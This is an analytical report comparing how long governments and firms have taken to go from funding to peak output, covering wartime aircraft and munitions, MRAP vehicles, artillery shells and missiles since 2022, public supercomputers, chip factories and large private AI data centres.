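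Military aircraft deliveries rose from fewer than 3,000 in 1950 to more than three times as many in 1953, the peak year. The lag from September 1950 to the peak was between 27 and 39 months. That is shorter than the 46 months in the Second World War, but the peak was less than a tenth as high.

The government had kept many of its wartime plants after 1945, some in use and some on standby. The National Industrial Reserve Act of 1948 set up a permanent reserve of factories and machine tools. The army restarted cartridge production at Lake City and reopened other ammunition works. Lockheed took over the plant in Marietta, Georgia, where Bell had made B-29s, and overhauled old bombers there before building the new B-47 jet bomber. Douglas reopened its Tulsa plant to build B-47s.

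A standby plant saves construction time, but the first product may not arrive any sooner. In the hypothetical aircraft plant described earlier, tooling took longer than construction, so an existing building would not have saved any time. A jet bomber needed new tooling, and most of the plant's 1944 workers had moved on. The reserve plants were more useful for shells, because army designs had changed little and much of the old equipment could make them again.

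Yet ammunition was the most visible failure. The army at first drew on its large stocks from 1945, and budget officials assumed for planning purposes that the fighting would soon end, so they had little reason to order new shells in quantity. Without those orders, the old plants could do little. Army witnesses later told Congress that new ammunition took roughly 18 months to two years to arrive after funding. In early 1953 General James Van Fleet, who had just left command of American ground forces in Korea, complained publicly of shortages, and a Senate subcommittee investigated. Deliveries peaked in 1953, the year of the armistice.

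Aircraft output also rose more slowly than it might have because Truman decided early in 1952 to spread deliveries over a longer period, which reduced the strain on the budget and kept production lines open for longer. Otherwise the lag might have been shorter or the peak higher, so the Korean figures don't show how fast the factories could have increased output with the reserve plants.

### What explains the differences

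| Programme | Counted from | Months to half of peak | Peak | Months to peak | Main reason the rise ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft, First World War | July 1917, appropriation | 8 or more | October 1918 | 15 or more | Armistice |
| US artillery shells, First World War | June 1917, appropriation | Unknown | October 1918 | 16 or more | Armistice |
| Hog Island cargo ships | September 1917, contract | 19 | September 1919 | 24 | End of wartime need |
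| British aircraft | February 1936, expansion plan | About 50 | March 1944 | 97 | Shortage of workers, heavier types |
| British aircraft | September 1939, outbreak of war | About 8 | March 1944 | 54 | As above |
| German munitions | September 1939, outbreak of war | About 38 | July 1944 | 58 | Bombing and loss of territory |
| German munitions | February 1942, Speer's appointment | About 9 | July 1944 | 29 | As above |
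| US aircraft, Korean War | September 1950, supplemental appropriation | Unknown | 1953 | 27 to 39 | Slower schedule, then armistice |
| US ammunition, Korean War | September 1950, supplemental appropriation | Unknown | 1953 | 27 to 39 | Armistice |
| US aircraft, Second World War | May 1940, Roosevelt's call | 30 | March 1944 | 46 | Reduced orders |

As with American aircraft, the choice of starting date affects the measured lag most. Counting from September 1939 instead of February 1936 shortens the British lag by 43 months, and counting from Speer's appointment instead of September 1939 halves the German lag.

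The effect of starting capacity is clearest in the American programmes of 1917, because they began almost together and none was short of money. Plants already making a similar rifle took four months to make the army's version. Curtiss was making trainers in large numbers within about six months. The DH-4, which needed a new engine and a redesign, took about a year to reach volume production, and the tank programme had built only 64 tanks after 19 months. In Germany, too, the firms that kept making one aircraft gained far more than the firm that kept changing aircraft.

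The effect of the rate of funding is harder to separate, because governments usually spend slowly when they see little danger and quickly when their industry is already expanding. In Britain, the clearest case, aircraft output was only about 2,800 in 1938, three years after rearmament began, then almost tripled in 1939 after the cabinet had approved much larger orders. The factories paid for in the slow years made that increase possible, so the early spending shortened the later build-up even though it produced few aircraft at the time.

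## Have weapons programmes since 2007 ramped up any faster?

Some programmes have ramped up faster, when the product already existed and several firms could make it. American deliveries of mine-resistant vehicles peaked in February 2008, 12 months after the Navy approved production. Artillery shell production has increased much more slowly. In March 2026, 46 months after Congress voted one of its first large sums for arming Ukraine, American plants were making 36,000 shells a month against a target of 100,000. For the Patriot PAC-3 MSE, a missile that shoots down other missiles, the Pentagon signed the largest contract only in July 2026, and the planned peak is about four years away.

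### Mine-resistant vehicles

The Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, is a heavy armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a buried bomb. Homemade bombs caused about 75 percent of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

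Marine commanders formally asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005. The Marine Corps added armour to its standard light truck, the Humvee, but commanders kept asking for something stronger. Late in 2006 the Corps ordered 280 mine-resistant vehicles from one firm while it prepared a competition for the rest. The Navy approved production in February 2007, and the Corps signed contracts with nine firms, each for up to 4,100 vehicles a year.

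The contracts did not set a total quantity, so officials could order in steps. They bought four vehicles from each firm for testing, then 395 from five firms, and larger lots as results came in. The Corps ended two contracts, one because the firm could not deliver its test vehicles in time and the other because the firm's vehicles failed the minimum requirements. The number of vehicles required grew from 1,169 in 2005 to 15,838 in 2008.

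| Month | Planned deliveries | Actual deliveries | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 74 | 64 | 4% |
| June 2007 | 90 | 72 | 5% |
| July 2007 | 154 | 161 | 11% |
| August 2007 | 199 | 183 | 13% |
| September 2007 | 269 | 314 | 22% |
| October 2007 | 418 | 453 | 32% |
| November 2007 | 929 | 842 | 59% |
| December 2007 | 1,076 | 1,189 | 83% |
| January 2008 | 1,265 | 929 | 65% |
| February 2008 | 1,293 | 1,428 | 100% |
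| March 2008 | 1,097 | 1,285 | 90% |
| April 2008 | 1,100 | 1,042 | 73% |
| May 2008 | 1,068 | 1,082 | 76% |

Firms delivered 9,044 vehicles in these 13 months, 12 more than planned, although officials may have revised the plan during that period. Parts shortages at two of the main firms in January partly explain the record in February. Deliveries from January to March averaged about 1,200 a month, a rate the firms had almost reached in December.

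The next table gives the lags in months from three starting dates.

| Starting date | To 10% of peak | To 50% | To peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005, Marine commanders' request | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| February 2007, approval of production | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| May 2007, MRAP becomes the Pentagon's top priority | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Monthly output of MRAP vehicles did not reach 90 percent of its peak until the peak month. *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Feickert 2008), a briefing for Congress, dates the major purchase to late 2007. Counting from then would cut the lag to a few months, but factories were already delivering hundreds of vehicles a month. The Pentagon took 24 months to get from the first request to approval, twice as long as industry took to get from approval to peak output.

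### Why the MRAP lag was short

The government asked for vehicles that firms had already developed and kept its own requirements to a minimum. Five firms received almost all the orders, and four of them had long made military or commercial vehicles in large numbers. Navistar, best known for its commercial trucks, received 37 percent. Each firm built its own design, so none had to teach a rival to make its vehicle or supply the whole army alone.

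Most of the money came after the ramp had begun. Congress appropriated about $3 billion in supplemental funds for fiscal 2007 and let the Pentagon move another $1.6 billion from other programmes. About $17 billion followed for fiscal 2008, which began in October 2007, one month before deliveries passed half of their peak. Four of the firms told GAO they had invested substantial capital of their own beforehand. Some bought steel and other critical parts before they had orders.

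The Pentagon also gave MRAP contracts a DX rating, which requires suppliers to fill them before any order without that rating. The Army waived a rule that limited purchases of armour plate to American and Canadian steel, and the Pentagon paid for more steel and tyre capacity. Few programmes competed with the MRAP for DX priority, whereas in 1941 so many orders carried the top rating that it lost its value.

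To move this fast, the services ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began, and the tests then found faults in reliability, handling and safety in every firm's design. The government accepted about 110 vehicles that it could not send to troops. The Army alone had to maintain more than 10,000 vehicles from five makers, each with its own parts and procedures.

After delivery, each vehicle also had to go to a Navy centre in Charleston, South Carolina, where workers fitted radios and bomb-jamming equipment before it could be used. The first ten vehicles waited almost 14 days for this work, which then took another 14. By March 2008 the whole process took less than ten days. The firms had delivered about 2,170 vehicles by the end of November 2007, but the Department of Defense (2007) expected to reach its goal of 1,500 in Iraq around 20 December.

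Deliveries fell after the spring because orders were running out, and the schedule dropped to 392 vehicles in November 2008. In *Survivable Vehicles for the Warfighters* (2008), programme manager Paul Mann compared the MRAP effort with the wartime Jeep, but American factories made more than 650,000 Jeeps. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) puts the MRAP total at a little over 16,000 vehicles for $22.7 billion. The programme was therefore fast partly because it was small enough for existing vehicle plants to handle.

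### Artillery shells since 2022

The standard heavy shell of Western armies is 155 millimetres in diameter. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American plants were making about 14,000 a month, roughly what the Army and Marine Corps fired in training. Congress paid to expand production through supplemental appropriations for Ukraine, passed in March, May, September and December 2022 according to general accounts. The lags here are counted from May 2022, when Congress voted about $40 billion in aid of all kinds.

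The early gains came from existing plants. Steel goes from Ohio to factories in Scranton and Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, which forge and machine the shell bodies. A plant in Iowa fills them with explosive, and most of the propellant and charges come from plants in Tennessee and at Radford, Virginia. The Radford plant made its first powder in 1941. The Army added buildings and equipment at these sites, according to the U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*. Output reached 28,000 shells a month during 2023, at most 19 months after the May 2022 appropriation, and about 40,000 a month in the second half of 2024.

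Officials kept setting more ambitious targets as output rose. In September 2023, the Pentagon raised its goal from 85,000 shells a month by 2028 to 100,000 a month in 2025, according to The Western Journal's *U.S. Army Can't Keep Up with Munitions Production*, which relies on Defense News. The interim targets in the next table come from The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed* and Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*.

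| Target set | Shells a month | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2023 | 85,000 | 2028 | Replaced by a higher target |
| September 2023 | 100,000 | 2025 | Missed |
| Early 2024 | 60,000 | October 2024 | About 40,000 |
| Early 2024 | 75,000 | April 2025 | About 40,000 |
| Early 2024 | 100,000 | October 2025 | Missed |
| During 2024 | 70,000 to 80,000 | End of 2024 | About 40,000 |
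| July 2025 | 100,000 | Mid-2026 | 36,000 in March 2026 |

In June 2025 the general in charge of ammunition expected the Army to reach its goal of 100,000 155mm rounds a month only a few months late (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). A month later an Army spokesman moved the date to the middle of 2026 and told reporters to "think spring" (Minadeo, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, 2025). By then output had been at 40,000 rounds a month for almost a year. The spokesman blamed the delay on supply chains and raw materials (Defense Daily, *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*).

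The most recent audited rate is lower still, at 36,000 a month in March 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports this figure from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026), published in July. The drop from 40,000 may reflect a difference in counting, since the Army's own figure is round and may describe a good month. On either figure, output had not grown for about a year and a half.

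| Plant making shell bodies | Planned for October 2025, a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |

Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the inspectors called shell bodies the limiting factor. But the four plants' figures add up to 46,000, which is 10,000 more than the number of finished shells, so filling and assembly may also have held back output.

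Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes inspectors who found that the Army is on track to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. The increase would come from a modernized plant in Iowa and new ones in Arkansas and Kansas. The Kansas plant can fill 12,000 a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. But filling is limited by the supply of shell bodies, and the three working plants that make them will produce only 71,000 a month even if they all meet their goals. That is too few for the more than 100,000 finished shells a month that Altman expects.

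### A new plant with no output

General Dynamics, a large arms maker, received the order for the Mesquite plant in November 2022 and opened it 18 months later, in May 2024. The Army spent $469 million on the plant. By March 2026, 40 months after the order, it had not made any shell bodies that met the specifications. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant reached peak output 40 months after ground-breaking.

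The delay goes back to an attempt to save time. General Dynamics proposed buying machinery for an older shell, the M107, and adapting it to the longer and heavier M795. The Army knew the process was unproven, but the equipment was available and officials expected adapting it to be quicker than ordering new machines. They described the plant to the inspectors as a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity". The company missed its first milestones within seven months. In August 2025 the Army ordered it to stop work, and the order lasted until the end of April 2026.

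General Dynamics has since agreed to replace the machinery and invest its own money, $200 million according to a Bloomberg report cited by Altman. The Army now plans on 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite, plus 9,000 a month from other suppliers that it expects to be available by December 2028. The inspectors noted that the Army had not explained how a plant with no usable output would reach the new rate.

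One failure had such a large effect because the programme had so few plants. Mesquite accounted for 30 percent of planned output and almost half the shortfall in March 2026. In 1943 the Army Air Forces could absorb the slow start at Willow Run because the San Diego plant was already making the same bomber at nearly its full rate.

GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, found that the Army had not based its expansion on the Pentagon's total need for shells, according to UA.News' *US auditors say there is no ammunition replenishment plan*. So the target of 100,000 a month may be more than the services will want to buy once they have refilled their depots. The United States has given away, sold or fired about 3.6 million shells since the invasion, and replacing them at 36,000 a month would take more than eight years.

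### Shells in Europe

In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine a million shells within 12 months. They delivered about half by the deadline and reached the million around the end of 2024. Many of these shells came from existing stocks or from outside the EU, so the roughly 20 months this took is not a production lag. In July 2023, the EU also adopted a law that set aside €500 million to help firms expand, with a goal of capacity for two million shells a year by the end of 2025. Capacity can be much higher than deliveries. These dates and amounts come from general accounts of the EU's programme.

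The German arms maker Rheinmetall broke ground for a new shell plant at Unterlüß, in Lower Saxony, in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later, in August 2025. Mesquite took the same time from order to opening, and American builders between 1940 and 1944 took the same time on average to get a first aircraft out of a new plant. Rheinmetall planned to make 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and 350,000 a year from 2027. If it meets the 2027 target, the lag from ground-breaking to planned peak will be about three to four years. Rheinmetall already operated at the site and had a large German order to fill.

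France has moved more slowly. It made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes about 60,000 a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). On 12 November 2026 the French procurement agency ordered an expansion of the filling and machining plant at La Chapelle-Saint-Ursin, with a target of 150,000 shells a year in 2029. Two weeks earlier a court had put Les Forges de Tarbes, the only French company that can make the hollow shell bodies, into receivership. The government is talking to four possible buyers. Kancs calls this a bottleneck property of arms production, meaning that the weakest part of the chain can limit total output however strong the rest is.

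*European Defence Readiness* (Kancs, 2025), by the same economist, estimates how long Europe would need to rebuild its forces to their 1990 size. It divides the stock a country wants by the rate of production and adds the lead time for the first delivery. Tanks would take 24 years with factories on one shift and 16 years with as many shifts as their tooling allows. Artillery would take 16 years and 10 years. Extra shifts therefore save at least a third of the time, but rebuilding still takes a decade or more. The calculation uses American production rates because no comparable European ones exist, and Kancs considers the results a lower bound. However, it holds the production rate constant, so it covers only existing tooling and leaves out any new plants.

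### The Patriot PAC-3 MSE

The PAC-3 MSE is the newest interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system. It destroys an incoming missile by hitting it, which requires a radar seeker in the nose, a solid rocket motor and very precise steering. Lockheed Martin, which assembles it, says it delivered about 500 in 2024 and 620 in 2025.

Demand for Patriot missiles rose sharply after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that American forces had about 2,200 of the two most modern Patriot types before the war and may have fired up to 67 percent of their Patriots. On 29 July the Pentagon awarded Lockheed a $58.6 billion contract that runs through fiscal 2032, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. The contract is meant to raise capacity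 from roughly 600 missiles a year to 2,000 by 2030. ExecutiveGov's *Eighteen Munitions Plants in the Works, Trump Tells UN* describes the award as an expansion of an existing contract that brought the contract's total value to nearly $59 billion.

All of this growth is still planned. Lockheed makes about 50 Patriots a month, and analysts estimate that about 20 of them go to the Pentagon. The rest presumably go to foreign customers. At 20 a month, replacing 67 percent of 2,200 missiles would take about six years. At 2,000 a year, it would take about nine months if the United States kept them all. CSIS expects the recovery to take at least three years.

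Suppliers will probably determine how fast output grows. Lockheed is placing a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple seeker output. Solid rocket motors are the tightest constraint across missile programmes, and Northrop Grumman has become a second source for the PAC-3's motor. Other missile programmes are expanding at the same time. The Pentagon wants to raise yearly capacity from 96 to 400 for the THAAD interceptor and from about 60 to more than 1,000 for the Tomahawk cruise missile.

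Simpler weapons may arrive sooner. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* contrasts complex missiles, which have lead times of several years, with cheap cruise missiles, for which the Pentagon designed agreements meant to move at the speed of commercial industry. In 1942, trainer aircraft similarly arrived sooner than bombers.

### Lags so far

| Programme | Counted from | Rate at the start, a month | Highest or latest delivered rate, a month | Target, a month | Months to half of peak or target | Months to peak or target |
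|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRAP | February 2007, approval | 10 | 1,428 (February 2008) | 1,293 | 9 | 12 |
| US 155-mm shells | May 2022, appropriation | About 14,000 | 36,000 (March 2026) | 100,000 | More than 46 | More than 46 |
| French 155-mm shells | February 2022, invasion | 2,500 | 5,000 (November 2026) | 12,500 in 2029 | More than 57 | 83 to 94, if on time |
| PAC-3 MSE | July 2026, contract | About 50 | About 50 | About 167 by 2030 | Not reached | 42 to 53, if on time |

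American aircraft production also took 46 months to reach its peak, counting from May 1940. Monthly output rose twentyfold in that time, while shell output has risen 2.6-fold since May 2022.

### What 1942 had that these programmes lacked

American planners in 1942 could convert civilian industry to arms production. The government halted car production that February, which freed large factories and their trained workers. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, describes this mass mobilization of commercial resources as an emergency measure and traces the decline of the arms industry since the Cold War. Its most striking example is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The United States made more than 1,000 nuclear weapons a year into the 1970s, but certified the first new core only in October 2024, 14 years after the modernization programme began.

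Since 2022, shell and missile makers have competed with a busy civilian economy for workers, steel and machine tools. The MRAP programme came closest to converting civilian industry, because commercial truck makers could switch some of their capacity to it. No civilian industry has comparable capacity to switch to modern shell bodies or missile seekers, and fewer workers now have the skills that transferred so easily from car plants to shell forging in 1941.

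Priority is easier to recreate. The DX rating worked for the MRAP in peacetime, and in 2026 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, the main law behind such powers. But in September he told the United Nations that 18 munitions plants were under construction, and the rating won't help any of them if they all have first call on rocket motors and explosives.

Long-term orders have been the most obvious thing missing. The Pentagon traditionally bought munitions a year at a time, so a supplier who built a new line risked having no customer two years later. The budget process adds to the uncertainty. The Pentagon has begun all but 12 of the last 49 fiscal years on temporary funding, which restricts increases in munitions production, according to GAO. In past shortages, the services often coped without more production. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base*, a National Defense University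 study, gives examples from the rationing of ammunition in Korea in 1952 to the conversion of nuclear cruise missiles for the air war over Kosovo in 1999.

These conditions explain the missile programmes better than the shell programme, which had money and a firm customer. The general in charge estimated in 2025 that 95 percent of the funds his office received went to the 155-millimetre calibre (Breaking Defense, 2025). Shell output stalled mainly because the machinery at one new plant did not work and the upgrade of an old one ran late. Engineers had similar failures in 1942, but dozens of plants could make up for them. Peacetime conditions contributed indirectly, because decades of small orders had left only a few factories that could make shell bodies.

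The 2026 contracts address the shortage of long orders with purchase commitments of up to seven years, but Congress still has to appropriate the money over that time. For fiscal 2027, barely a third of the Army's planned munitions investment was in the regular budget, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Defense Appropriators See 'Risk' With Army's Reconciliation Plan*. The Army hoped to get the rest through a separate budget bill, and the senators who lead the drafting of the yearly defence spending bill saw a risk in that. A firm deciding whether to build a second production line has to judge whether the money will arrive.

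## How long has public money taken to produce computing capacity?

Public supercomputers have taken between 20 months and more than five years to get from funding to full operation. Timelines for chip factories vary as widely. One plant that the United States subsidised under an August 2022 law was in volume production 27 months later, and another will need at least seven years. Some private firms have been much faster. Elon Musk's xAI had a cluster of 100,000 AI chips online just over four months after builders started work, but it began with an empty factory building and brought in its own generators.

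For computing, it is more useful to know when the first chips, half the chips and all the chips were working than which month deliveries peaked.

### El Capitan

El Capitan is a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, built to simulate nuclear weapons. The government asked for bids in spring 2018, according to Exchange Monitor. The laboratory signed a contract with the computer maker Cray on 3 July 2019. The Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* gave late 2022 as the planned delivery date.

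GeekWire reproduces Cray's filing to investors, which gives a price of about $523 million for the machine and its support. The rest of the $600 million presumably paid for development work. The government had funded only about $5 million when the laboratory signed the contract, and the remainder depended on later budgets. The laboratory could also cancel at a checkpoint planned for 2021. Cray expected that more than $400 million might come due in the six months or so before the laboratory accepted the finished machine, so payments were concentrated at the end, as they often were for wartime weapons.

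| Step | Planned in 2019 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Late 2022 | March to May 2024 |
| Acceptance | March 2023 | October 2024 |
| Regular use | Late 2023 | March 2025, for classified work |

*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), the laboratory's own account, gives the actual dates. El Capitan was accepted 63 months after the contract, 19 months late, and classified work began five months later.

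Most of the time passed before anyone assembled the machine. Construction started in May 2023 (*World's fastest supercomputer El Capitan goes online*, 2025), 46 months after the contract. The computer's main chip did not exist when Cray sold it. The chip company AMD launched the chip in December 2023, three months before the first blades (the boards that carry the chips) reached the laboratory. The laboratory used part of the wait to raise the power supply of its main computing building from 45 to 85 megawatts, according to general accounts.

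The government got a machine with a peak speed of 2.7 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second), up from the 1.5 it had ordered. The contract let both sides set new targets after the checkpoint. It also let the laboratory accept a smaller machine if memory and storage prices rose, and Cray thought the price adjustments could exceed $100 million. A fixed budget can therefore buy less compute than the government expected when it signed.

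After delivery, engineers still had to make the parts work together. Installation ran through May 2024, administrators got access in June, and the first users followed, working outside the classified network. The vendor had to run more than a dozen test programs, from molecular dynamics to an artificial neural network. LeGendre and Bertsch describe a problem that appears only at very large scale. When thousands of processors start the same program, they all search for the same files at once and can overwhelm the shared storage. The laboratory therefore adopted a tool that first copies the files to each part of the machine. It turned the tool on by default and had to adapt it to many kinds of program.

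### Isambard-AI

The British government announced in September 2023 that the University of Bristol would host a national AI supercomputer, and committed £225 million to it that November (both dates are from general accounts). The university put the first 168 chips online in May 2024, six months after the funding commitment. *Ground-breaking moment for science, innovation and technology* (University of Bristol, 2024) quotes the manufacturer, HPE, as saying that going from the design to a working system took three months.

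But the 168 chips were 3 percent of the total, and they were housed temporarily in a modular data centre intended for another of the university's computers. The university expected the other 5,280 chips that summer, but launched the complete machine on 17 July 2025, about a year later and 20 months after the funding. Isambard-AI was working slightly before the launch, since it ranked eleventh in the June 2025 world ranking, reproduced in TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*.

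The University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* says the whole Isambard-AI project took just under 24 months, and that such a facility usually takes four to five years. The university was praising its own work, but El Capitan did take four to five years. Isambard-AI's builders had the advantage of buying a chip that Nvidia already had in production and assembling the data centre off site in modules, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*.

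A change of government can add more time than construction does. In October 2023 ministers also chose Edinburgh as the site of a much larger supercomputer. A new government withdrew the project's £800 million in August 2024 and promised up to £750 million in June 2025, according to general accounts. The project lost at least ten months for reasons unrelated to chips or buildings.

### JUPITER

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is Europe's largest public supercomputer. Its dates come from general accounts. The EU passed the law that funded its share in July 2021, chose Jülich in June 2022 and signed the contract in October 2023. By June 2025, JUPITER ranked fourth in the world at 0.793 exaflops. The German chancellor inaugurated it that September, and it passed one exaflop in the November ranking.

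The main part of JUPITER, at Jülich, uses the same chip as Isambard-AI, at Bristol. JUPITER took 23 months from contract to inauguration for about 24,000 chips, and Isambard-AI took 20 months from funding to launch for 5,448, so size made little difference to the lag. The purchase took longer at Jülich, where 16 months passed between the choice of site and the contract.

| Machine | Announced | Money or contract | First part working | Full operation | Chips | Months from money or contract to full operation |
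|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | August 2019 | July 2019 | June 2024 | October 2024 (classified use March 2025) | 44,544 | 63 (68) |
| JUPITER | June 2022 | October 2023 | By June 2025 | September 2025 | About 24,000 | 23 |
| Isambard-AI | September 2023 | November 2023 | May 2024 | July 2025 | 5,448 | 20 |

JUPITER's lag would be 39 months counted from the choice of site, or 50 months from the 2021 law. By November 2025, El Capitan had grown to 45,056 chips and could draw up to 34.8 megawatts, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's *El Capitan*.

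### Larger public programmes announced in 2025

Governments have since announced much larger systems. The dates here are plans taken from general accounts of the announcements, so they cannot be used as measured lags.

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced several AI systems with private partners. The systems later became part of the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research.

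| System | Laboratory | Size | Planned date | Months from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD chips, number not given | Early 2026 | About 3 to 6 |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia chips | First half of 2026 | Up to 8 |
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 Nvidia chips | None given | Unknown |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Successor to an exascale machine | Delivery in 2028, users in 2029 | About 39 to 50 to first users |

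The planned lags within one department differ more than tenfold. Discovery follows the same traditional route as El Capitan, with a competition and chips still in development. For the other three systems, companies provide some of the money and equipment in return for a share of the computing time, so the department can start before Congress has voted the full cost. Lux and Equinox also use chips that were already on sale. The executive order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate a first working version of its research platform, but the demonstration can run on existing computers.

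In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for four or five AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as JUPITER. By June, 76 groups had expressed interest. The Commission had hoped to open the formal competition by the end of 2025, but governments first had to amend the law that set up the EU's supercomputing body, which they did in January 2026, 11 months after the announcement. By comparison, Bristol had its first chips running 8 months after the government chose it. JUPITER took 16 months to get from a chosen site to a contract, and a gigafactory also has to attract private investors, so getting to a contract could take as long as building a smaller machine.

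China's best-documented state programme is East Data, West Computing. In February 2022 the government approved eight regional hubs and ten data-centre clusters, to move computing from the crowded coast to provinces with cheap land and power. Officials reported in 2024 that direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June of that year, 28 months after the launch. The hubs held 1.95 million standard server racks, but only about 63 percent were in use, which shows that a state can fund data centres faster than customers fill them. These figures don't give a precise lag between funding and capacity, because some of the racks were older than the programme and many held ordinary servers.

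### Chip factories

Every programme above depends on a supply of chips. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. It provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States, and a tax credit for building them. The dates in this part come from general accounts of the industry.

The grants came slowly. The Commerce Department opened applications in February 2023 and made its first preliminary award that December. It made the first final award, to a small company in Minnesota, in September 2024, 25 months after the act became law. The department then finalised most of the large awards by the end of that year.

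| First plant at | Announced | Construction began | Final award | Output first planned for | Output began or now expected | Months from the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, Arizona | May 2020 | 2021 | November 2024 | 2024 | Late 2024 | About 27 |
| Texas Instruments, Sherman, Texas | November 2021 | May 2022 | December 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | 40 |
| Intel, near Columbus, Ohio | January 2022 | September 2022 | November 2024 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | At least 89 |

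Texas Instruments, which makes simpler chips for cars and industrial machines, opened its plant on schedule, about 43 months after breaking ground. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, postponed its plant to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers, but started volume production in late 2024. In February 2025, Intel delayed its Ohio plant to the end of the decade. Intel was losing money and did not yet have the customers to fill the plant, so a subsidy could not speed up construction.

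The companies had announced all three plants before the act passed, so these lags do not really measure the time from funding to output. TSMC received its final award in the same quarter that its plant reached volume production, so the grant cannot have paid for construction, although TSMC may have spent more because it expected the grant. If a company waited for its award before starting a plant, the wait would add to the three to four years of construction.

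Chips also need further processing after they leave the factory and before they can go into an AI data centre. When Nvidia's main AI chip entered production in Arizona in 2025, the wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) still had to go to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins the chips to their memory. Upgrading an existing factory adds supply faster than building a new one, and takes about two years according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

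### Private data centres

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks large AI data centres using satellite photographs, permits and company statements. It measures their size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, so that different chips can be added together. The table draws on its pages on four sites: *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The megawatt figures cover only the computing equipment, not cooling.

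| Site | Work began | First large block | Months | Later size | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis (xAI) | April 2024 | 100,000 units, 139 MW, September 2024 | 4 | 276,000 units, 340 MW, July 2025 | 15 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | February 2025 | 278,000 units, 239 MW, October 2025 | 8 | 1.1 million units, 946 MW, June 2026 | 16 |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | 127,000 units, 103 MW, September 2025 | 16 | 1.0 million units, 824 MW, November 2026 | 29 |
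| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | 300,000 units, 398 MW, June 2025 | 16 | 818,000 units, 1,037 MW, October 2026 | 32 |

Many of these dates are estimates. The final dates for Abilene and New Carlisle are based on how long earlier buildings at the same sites took. When no document shows when a building began operating, Epoch AI assumes it began 150 days after the roof was completed, or later if cooling or power is missing. Its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

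The private sites are also much larger than the public machines. By 11 August 2024, less than four months after work began, Colossus 1 had 25,000 chips, about as many as JUPITER has in total.

Abilene and New Carlisle, where builders started on open land, both took 16 months to bring their first large block online. The two xAI sites, where a building already stood, took 4 and 8 months. Abilene then grew steadily as its eight identical buildings opened, much like the wartime aircraft plants that started one after another. It reached half its capacity after 24 months, three quarters after 27 and all of it after 29.

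Amazon plans 14 more buildings at New Carlisle. Epoch expects them to be running in March 2028, bringing the site's total to 1,925 MW. The site took 22 months to pass half of its October 2026 capacity, but if it grows as planned, it will have taken 32 months to reach half of its final capacity. Like the American aircraft programme of 1918, a site still under construction looks faster than it will once finished.

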